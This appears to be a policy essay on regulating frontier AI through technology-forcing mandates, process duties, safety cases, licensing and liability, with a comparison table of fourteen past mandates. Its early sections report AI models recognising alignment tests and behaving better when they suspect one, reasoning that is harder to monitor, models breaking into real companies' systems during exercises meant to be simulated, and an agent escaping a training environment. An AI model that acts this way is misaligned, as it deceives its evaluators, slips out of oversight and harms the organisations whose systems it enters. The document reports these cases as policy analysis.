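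Developers are much less able to establish what a model will do when nobody is testing it. One approach to this problem is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Researchers once hoped to explain networks completely, which might have let them check a model's aims directly. Google DeepMind's team turned away from that ambition in 2025 (Nanda, Engels et al., *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). Anthropic's team has done much the same, and now favours work that could improve safety within 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Anthropic already uses some of its tools to monitor models, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

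The main alternative is to read what a model writes as it reasons. This is becoming less informative, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate.

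Models also increasingly recognise tests. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising evaluations and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers suppressed part of the internal signal associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%, according to Nanda and colleagues. By December 2026, the AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

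A hypothetical model shows how much this could distort a result. Suppose it misbehaves 8% of the time when it does not suspect a test and never when it does, and it suspects a test in 96% of the trials:

measured rate = 0.96 × 0% + 0.04 × 8% = 0.32%

The tester would see misbehaviour in about one trial in 300, whereas a user might see it in one case in 12. The difference is less clear-cut in real models, because a model may behave the same way even when its reasoning includes the possibility of a test. But the tester cannot tell from the test result alone whether it does, just as regulators could not tell from laboratory figures what Volkswagen's diesel cars emitted on the road.

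A model can also mistake reality for a test. In the summer of 2026, Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises that were supposed to be simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. More realistic tests might be harder for models to recognise, but they would not correct a model that treats real systems as part of an exercise.

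Methods of evaluating AI can become less reliable as the models improve, whereas a catalytic converter does not become less effective because engineers have built a better engine. This creates a problem for any duty tied to the state of the art, because a developer could comply by using the best methods available and still learn less about its newest model than it knew about the previous one.

### The first investigations

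Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can evaluate these models itself, restrict their sale and impose fines as large as those for breaking the marking duty.

The Commission soon had a reason to use these powers. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and Anthropic reported that Claude had gained access to three organisations' systems. In October the Commission asked both companies for more information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies.

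The companies may argue that the Act does not cover what happened. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied, because the models were being tested at the time. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development of AI models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service", but it also provides that "testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion". The Act defines such testing as a trial outside a laboratory or simulated environment. A company whose simulation accidentally connected to the internet can argue that it never meant to run a real-world test.

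The Commission has two good counterarguments. First, if a model was already on sale, further tests of it did not take place "prior to" its release. Second, Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from a model's development, and that coverage would mean little if all development were exempt. Stanciuc reports that officials may treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. That reading fits Article 55 better than treating the tests themselves as unlawful.

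If the companies win, the Act will have a serious gap. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had run the models without their usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure what they could do. This is a sensible way to test a model, but it makes a containment failure more dangerous. Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

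California's law probably would not have required the companies to report these break-ins. Its definition of a critical safety incident generally requires death, injury or a catastrophe, though it also covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The companies disclosed the break-ins anyway, but a less open company could have kept similar ones secret.

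### Limits tied to proof of safeguards

In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed a rule much closer to technology forcing. They argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and that a company should have to show its safeguards are good enough before passing a limit. They proposed that the first limit depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

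Unlike the carmakers in 1970, developers would have no date to meet, but they could not build more capable models until the safety techniques were ready. They would bear the cost of any delay, so they would have a strong reason to pay for safety research. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the essay does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

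OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Models learn first by predicting text, a stage called pretraining. For a test passage of *N* tokens, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

loss = −(sum of ln *p*) ÷ *N*

perplexity = e^loss

If the model gives every correct token a probability of one in eight, the loss is 2.08 and the perplexity is 8. If the probability rises to one in six, the loss falls to 1.79 and the perplexity to 6. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's scores and suggested limits based on loss and other measurements.

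Anthropic's chief science officer replied within two weeks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

The measure ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results. According to Kaplan's figures, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 set out in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of general capability, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though GPT-4.5 was the weaker model.

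Developers could also easily stay under the limit by making the loss figure worse without making the model weaker. A limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some of its recent incidents.

OpenAI's history supports the first objection. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores despite being released almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have done little to slow OpenAI in that time. The post adds that companies split text into tokens differently and train on different data, which makes their scores hard to compare. It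 still supports using perplexity as one measure among several.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a cap on perplexity would slow AI progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose about 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). A cap could therefore at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading companies' models, especially if a cap led them to focus entirely on the later stages of training.

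Halving the pace would still give safety researchers more time, and Pachocki never proposed to rely on loss alone. Kaplan's criticism is therefore a better argument for adding metrics than for rejecting limits. Kaplan suggests also tracking a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) likewise wants to know how much of the work of building new models is done by AI, and whether people are getting better at monitoring it.

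Companies have also slowed down voluntarily. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development and delayed pretraining of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. These delays are costly, but a company can end them whenever it likes.

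### Safety cases

A limit on capability needs a way to decide when the safeguards are good enough. Many researchers favour a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to make the argument, and the regulator checks it for flaws.

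Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four arguments that an AI developer could make:

- **Inability**: the model is not capable of causing a catastrophe.
- **Control**: the model might try, but monitoring and restrictions would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness**: the model could cause a catastrophe but would not.
- **Deference**: AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge the model to be safe.

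The argument that a model is unable to cause serious harm is the easiest to support with tests, but it is becoming harder to make because some models can break into real companies. The argument that safeguards would control a model depends partly on monitoring, which is becoming less informative. Arguing that a model is trustworthy requires evidence of how it behaves when it does not suspect a test, and deferring to another AI's judgement requires developers to have shown that the other AI is trustworthy. A safety case would force the developer to show where such evidence is missing, though it would not supply it. The reports required by the EU's Code of Practice already resemble safety cases, but each company decides how much risk is acceptable.

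Critics worry that safety cases become paperwork. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, soon after contractors and officials had completed a safety case for the fleet. In his official review (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it assumed the Nimrod was safe because of its long service record, and they missed the danger that caused the crash.

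Independent reviewers can catch such mistakes if they have enough access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's August report for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But they worked only from the report, so they could find weak arguments in it and could not find any evidence the company had omitted. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication. METR expects different terms in future.

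### Licensing and liability

Under a licensing system, a developer would need a regulator's approval before training or releasing a model, which would give its safety case legal force. Altman suggested a licensing agency to the US Senate in 2023. The developer would bear the burden of proof, so uncertainty about whether a model is safe would delay the model rather than the regulation. Opponents argue that licensing would protect large companies from competitors that cannot afford the process. The regulator would also need people able to judge the evidence, most of whom work for the companies it would license. And if developers cannot yet make a convincing safety case for a very capable model, the regulator would have to either refuse every application for such models or accept weak safety cases.

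Liability avoids this choice, since developers decide for themselves which precautions are worth the money and pay if they are wrong. Its main weakness is that no company can pay for a large enough disaster. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, and its developer is worth $1 trillion:

expected harm = 0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

expected liability = 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

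The developer has a financial reason to spend up to $1 billion to prevent the disaster, a tenth of what prevention is worth to society. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes that courts add punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Developers would then pay for some of the risk before a catastrophe. The break-ins of 2026 might be such cases, but a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, with no better science than regulators have.

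The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. The EU's revised product liability rules, which cover software sold from 9 December 2026, let people claim compensation for injury or property damage. Most member states keep the defence that a defect was undiscoverable. This defence would help developers most when the science of evaluation is weakest.

### Disclosure first

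Supporters of disclosure think legislators should find out what happens inside AI companies before setting limits. SB 53 follows this approach. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* goes further and proposes regular figures on how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations the same kind of access as its own risk assessment teams, so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents.

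Disclosure is technically easy and could supply the baseline that any later performance standard would need. Perplexity scores were a trade secret until November 2026, and within two weeks of their release outsiders had found flaws in the proposed limit and estimated its effect. But both companies published voluntarily and chose what to measure. New York's law on hiring software illustrates the risk of letting companies decide for themselves whether a duty to publish applies to them. Disclosure also takes time, a serious objection if the capabilities of concern are only a year or two away.

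### Whether forcing rules would backfire

Opponents of binding limits argue that companies would optimise for whatever legislators measured. The dispute over perplexity offers a concrete example, since a limit on it could steer developers towards a riskier way of training. The same objection applies to limits on computing power, and to any fixed set of alignment tests once models can recognise them. Regulators could respond by using several measures and changing the tests often, but this would make it harder for companies to plan.

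Opponents also predict that strict rules would drive development elsewhere. In 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047 would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Wiener replied that the bill covered any company doing business in the state, so a company that moved its offices would still be covered. The EU's duties work the same way. A company can avoid such a law only by leaving the market, and few would readily leave California's or the EU's.

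Amodei and Kaplan are most concerned that AI will build more powerful AI without human oversight, which could happen before a company sells anything. SB 53 requires developers to assess the risks of models they use internally, but California cannot easily enforce this against a laboratory in another country. OpenAI says all the leading companies should accept the same limits so that careful ones do not fall behind. According to Altman, these companies agreed in the White House Accords to establish standards and best practices for safety. Shared limits would need more than that, because each company would want to verify that its competitors were complying.

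## What separated the mandates that built capability from those that did not

Of the fourteen mandates below, only the 1970 exhaust limits and CALEA clearly produced real capability. The British and Australian age rules have produced some.

| Mandate | Legal device | Working prototype? | Independent test of the result? | Who judged feasibility | Penalty | Anyone trying to defeat it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
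| US exhaust limits, 1970 | Technology-forcing standard | Yes, but not durable | Yes | EPA and National Academy of Sciences | $10,000 per car | Few at first, later Volkswagen | Real capability, years late |
| US airbag rule, 1970 | Technology-forcing standard | Yes | Yes, crash tests | The safety agency | Fines | No | Almost 20 years late |
| California electric-car mandate, 1990 | Technology-forcing standard | No adequate battery | Yes | State board and expert panel | Fines, or buying credits | No | Missed its dates, later helped Tesla |
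| CALEA, 1994 | Performance standard, safe harbour, extensions | Yes | No | Industry, then FCC | $10,000 a day | Not the carriers | Real capability, years late |
| COPPA parental consent, 1998 | Feasibility hedge | Yes | No | FTC | Fines | Children | Box-ticking |
| US cellulosic biofuel targets, 2007 | Target with a yearly adjustment | Not at commercial scale | Yes | EPA | Fines on refiners | No | No fuel in 2010 or 2011 |
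| New York's Local Law 144, 2021 | Process duty | Yes, a calculation | Of a ratio only | City department | Up to $1,500 a day | Employers could opt out | Box-ticking |
| US state age checks, from 2023 | Mostly process duties | Yes | Not for minors | Legislatures | $10,000 a day in Texas | Users and some websites | Mostly withdrawal and evasion |
| UK age checks, 2023 | "Highly effective" standard without a figure | Yes | In part | Ofcom | £18 million or 10% of revenue | Some children and websites | Wide use, some real capability |
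| UK scanning orders, 2023 | Dormant power | Not one that keeps messages secure | No | Ofcom | £18 million or 10% of revenue | Offenders | No known use |
| UK notice to Apple, 2025 | Order to keep a capability | Yes, Apple's existing access | No | Home Secretary | Injunction | Criminals | Old access kept, encryption withdrawn |
| Australia's minimum age of 16, 2024 | "Reasonable steps" | Yes | Regulator's survey | eSafety | A$49.5 million | Children | Share with accounts down by a fifth |
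| EU marking of AI content, 2024 | Feasibility hedge | Yes, but weak for text | No | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Deceivers | Too early to judge |
| Colorado's SB 24-205, 2024 | Duty of care with a presumption for firms | No agreed measure | No | Nobody | Attorney general's lawsuit | No | Repealed before it applied |

A mandate's legal device is a poor guide to its outcome. California's electric-car mandate used the same device as the exhaust limits but missed its deadlines, while CALEA succeeded with a safe harbour and repeated extensions.

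### Research on technology forcing

The airbag rule is close to a controlled comparison with the exhaust limits because it bound the same companies in the same years. In 1970 federal safety regulators ordered carmakers to fit restraints that worked without any action by the occupant, which in practice meant airbags. The deadline was July 1973 for front seats and July 1974 for the rest. General Motors started making airbag-equipped cars for sale in 1974, yet airbags did not become compulsory for nearly 20 years.

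Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, attribute the difference to politics and the way the agencies implemented the rules, rather than to complexity or cost. The EPA could delay its standard by one year, which it did, but any longer delay needed Congress. The safety agency could postpone its own standard, so carmakers had more to gain from fighting it.

Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, doubt that introducing a device shows it is ready. General Motors and Ford stopped offering airbags in the late 1970s after poor sales and a controversy over the danger to out-of-position occupants. Their patent data also complicate the idea that the airbag rule failed. Airbag patents rose with the cost of complying with safety rules, while seat-belt patents did not, so the rule apparently forced invention long before adoption.

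Lee and colleagues' results for exhaust controls are less clear. Over the whole period from 1970 to 1998, compliance costs did not predict patents, which they attribute to the 1980s, when Congress set no new limits. Patenting rose until 1976 or 1977, ahead of the limits for 1980 and 1981, and again until 1992 or 1993, ahead of those for 1994. They think firms invent before a deadline and then stop. But Congress also relaxed the limits in 1977, which could explain the decline that followed equally well.

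ITIF's *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018), a literature review from an American think tank, lists twelve conditions that make innovation more likely. They include expensive compliance, credible enforcement, rules that industry expects to become stricter, several promising technical routes, firms with money to spare, and competition. It found no condition or combination that guarantees success, and innovation does not require all twelve. The exhaust limits, for example, worked even though the government had accused the largest carmakers of colluding.

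### Research on process duties

Technology forcing needs a result that someone can measure. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, consider what a government can do without one. Their term covers rules that make firms plan for a public goal, which are process duties. They compare these with performance standards and with rules that prescribe a particular technology, and their advice depends on two things:

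| | Firms are similar and change slowly | Firms differ or change quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **Result is cheap to measure** | Performance standard or prescribed technology | Performance standard |
| **Result is costly to measure** | Prescribed technology | Process duty |

Their best evidence comes from a 1996 rule that required American meat and poultry plants to identify where contamination could occur, set a limit for each point, and record whether they kept to it. The US Department of Agriculture sampled meat before and after, and found that *Salmonella* had become 10 to 60% less common, depending on the product. Yet when the department examined 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, mostly because the plant had not fully analysed its hazards. Either the planning helped even when it was incomplete, or something else reduced the contamination.

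Some of Coglianese and Lazer's other evidence is weaker. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but the federal planning rule for chemical plants dates only from 1992. They acknowledge that such before-and-after figures do not control for other causes.

Fourteen states had made factories plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) compared factories there with factories elsewhere, using data on about 31,000 plants. Total releases fell more where the planning laws applied, so process duties can produce real capability. Even so, Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, expect the gains to be too small or unreliable for such rules to be the mainstay of environmental protection.

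Researchers in the meat and factory studies had figures for the harm itself, counted in infected samples or pounds of chemicals, but COPPA and Local Law 144 produce no comparable figure.

### When paperwork replaces the result

*Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) explains how American employers came to satisfy civil rights law with policies and procedures that did little to reduce discrimination. The law was vague, so employers created grievance procedures and similar structures to show good faith. Judges then helped turn these structures into a legal standard. According to a review of the book, judges first mentioned the structures in their opinions, then treated them as relevant, and finally accepted their mere presence as evidence of compliance.

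In a comment on Edelman's book, the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec identifies three causes of symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and intermediaries who interpret the law for companies. Local Law 144 has all three. Colorado's legislature went further and wrote a presumption in favour of documented effort into the statute, so judges would not have had to develop one case by case.

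Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, interviewed engineers, privacy staff and executives of firms that sell compliance products, and found the same process in privacy law, with training sessions, audits and paper trails taking the place of actual protection. Interviews are good evidence of how this happens, but they cannot show how much privacy people lost as a result.

CALEA is a problem for this theory because its safe harbour required courts and regulators to defer to a standard that the industry had written, yet carriers still built wiretaps that worked. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019) also argues that turning legal duties into management routines is not always harmful, and the *Salmonella* figures are consistent with that.

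### Applying the research to AI

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for uniform tests. They would mostly require developers to plan, monitor and correct problems, though they warn that good results are "never guaranteed". They make an exception for narrow tools such as automatic brakes, which can be tested in the same way as any other brake.

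That exception applies to many of the entries in the table. Estimating age from a face, detecting a watermark and matching known abuse images are narrow tasks with measurable error rates. Legislators and regulators could have set maximum error rates for these tasks, but mostly chose not to.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) criticises the EU AI Act for fixing detailed procedures, because a procedure that suits credit scoring may be wrong for content moderation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends process duties as a way to collect the evidence needed for better rules, and proposes fifteen policies for doing so. Local Law 144 partly supports this view. Researchers learned from it how often applicants' race and sex are missing from hiring data, but employers decided which results the researchers saw.

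Independent audits might prevent such selection. Illinois has enacted a law that requires large frontier developers to undergo them, while similar laws rely mainly on the developers' own documents, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). But Coglianese and Lazer expected auditors, who want to please their clients, to be at least slightly more lenient than government inspectors.

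An auditor's reputation should limit this leniency, since a scandal with one client could drive away many others. Langenbucher (2026) explains in *AI Gatekeepers* that this works only if outsiders can see when an auditor has failed, and if no client pays enough to make the risk worthwhile. Langenbucher proposes public accreditation, rules on independence, and disclosure of testing methods. These would help, but an auditor that approves a dangerous AI model may still look competent for years.

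### Six explanations

**How close the technology was** explains much of the difference. Engineers already had a catalytic converter and knew how to copy a phone call inside a switch, but nobody had an adequate car battery or a commercial plant for cellulosic fuel. The airbag rule fits this explanation worst, because carmakers had a product to sell and still avoided the requirement for almost two decades. Britain's 2017 age-check law, which the country later abandoned, is a similar case.

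**Measurability** makes token compliance harder, but it cannot make a technology work. Everyone could count the gallons of cellulosic fuel, but the count was zero for the first two years. CALEA is the worst fit for measurability as an explanation, because it produced real capability although nobody knew how many switches complied. Police did learn whether a carrier was ready whenever they brought it a court order, which may have partly served as a test.

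**Outside suppliers** had a reason to improve catalysts, wiretap software and age checks. The biofuel targets fit this pattern worst, since Congress promised producers a market and the producers still delivered nothing. What the supplier sells also matters. At least eleven firms found work under Local Law 144, but they sold audits, and their income did not depend on whether hiring became fairer.

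**Credible penalties** look less important than one might expect, at least if the penalty means a fine. The exhaust limits are the clearest counterexample, because a federal court thought the EPA would never shut the car industry down. The FBI had not taken any carrier to court under CALEA by 2006. Carmakers do seem to have believed in the deadline. They expected to need catalysts soon, even if Congress or the EPA moved the exact date.

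**A dated escape clause based on evidence** probably helps when it makes delay hard to obtain. The EPA could suspend the 1975 exhaust limits only once, whereas the FTC kept extending "email plus" without asking websites to show that they had looked for anything better. British age checks fit this pattern worst, because they spread within months although the Act gave websites no such clause. But the tools were already on sale, so few websites could honestly have invoked one.

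Most of the newer mandates face **adversaries**, people who change their behaviour to get around the technology, as when a 14-year-old tries another website. The older mandates, such as those that required catalysts to remove nitrogen oxides, did not have this problem. Australia's minimum age fits this distinction worst, because the share of children with an account fell by a fifth even though many wanted to keep theirs. Adversaries usually make a technology less effective but not useless, since many people give up when evasion takes effort.

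None of these explanations works alone. The combination that fits best has three conditions: engineers knew in principle how to do what the law required, someone outside the regulated company would notice a failure, and the industry expected the duty to take effect. The exhaust limits and CALEA met all three. The airbag rule had no deadline that stayed fixed, and the biofuel targets had no process that worked at scale. Under Local Law 144, nobody could tell whether hiring had changed.

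### Early demands and self-conflicting demands

Some legal demands cannot be met yet because no one has found a way to do it, while others contain requirements that conflict with each other. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a perfect tool would satisfy the law.

| Demand | What a perfect tool could do | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Cars without exhaust | Meet it | Early |
| Large volumes of fuel from grass and wood | Meet it | Early |
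| Telling from a face whether someone is 15 or 16 | Reduce errors, but a face does not show a birthday | Early, with a limit |
| A mark on text that is hard to remove and hard to forge | Unknown; current methods sacrifice one for the other | Possibly conflicting |
| Messages that only sender and recipient can read, with access for police | Fail one part | Conflicting |
| Every measure of fairness at once, for groups with different base rates | Fail at least one | Conflicting |

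Time and money help when a mandate is ahead of the technology. California's electric-car mandate came about two decades before the battery it needed. But no amount of money can meet a mandate that contradicts itself, such as one requiring messages that a third party both can and cannot read.

Officials who want police access to encrypted data can consistently demand that companies remain able to help investigators, but this demand conflicts with a government promise that nobody's security will suffer. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can impose the same maximum fine for failing to check ages and for ignoring an order to scan messages. Age checks are in wide use, while Ofcom has no known scanning order to enforce. One reason for the difference is that the government never settled what should happen to encryption.

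When a law's aims conflict, the legislature has to decide which one gives way. Congress made that choice in CALEA by exempting encryption that the carrier could not undo, and Australia's parliament made it in its encryption law by banning systemic weaknesses. EU legislators have not made a similar choice about bias, and postponing the duties will not help any committee write a standard that satisfies every measure of fairness.

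If a mandate demands something engineers cannot deliver yet, a feasibility clause means the duty can grow as the technology improves. But if the mandate's requirements conflict with each other, "as far as technically feasible" lets each company decide which requirement to fail, and it may not tell anyone which it chose.

A demand that engineers cannot yet meet can be mistaken for one whose aims conflict. A catalyst needs spare oxygen to burn off carbon monoxide but removes nitrogen oxides best without it, so the exhaust limits could once have looked contradictory. The three-way catalyst later removed both pollutants. A legislature should therefore not accept that two aims conflict just because existing methods cannot achieve both. A mathematical proof shows that the fairness measures conflict, and the conflict over end-to-end encryption follows from its definition. The problem with text watermarks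 may still be solvable.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

Fourteen cases are too few to separate six explanations. If each explanation is either true or false of a case, there are 64 possible combinations, and most have no example in the table. Several outcomes are also matters of judgement. For example, someone who cares mainly about invention could count the airbag rule as a success.

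The selection of cases is also biased. Writers return to the exhaust limits because they worked, and nobody keeps a list of mandates that failed quietly. But failures that ended in court are easy to find because judges described them in detail. It is hard to know which bias is larger.

Several of the laws are very new. The EU's marking duty has applied for four months, Australia's minimum age for almost a year, and the British age-check duty on social media for less than a year and a half. At a similar stage, the exhaust limits would have looked like a failure, because almost no test car had met them.

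Finally, there is seldom evidence of what would have happened without the law. The studies of factory planning laws and of state age checks could compare states with and without a law, but most other mandates took effect across a whole country at once.
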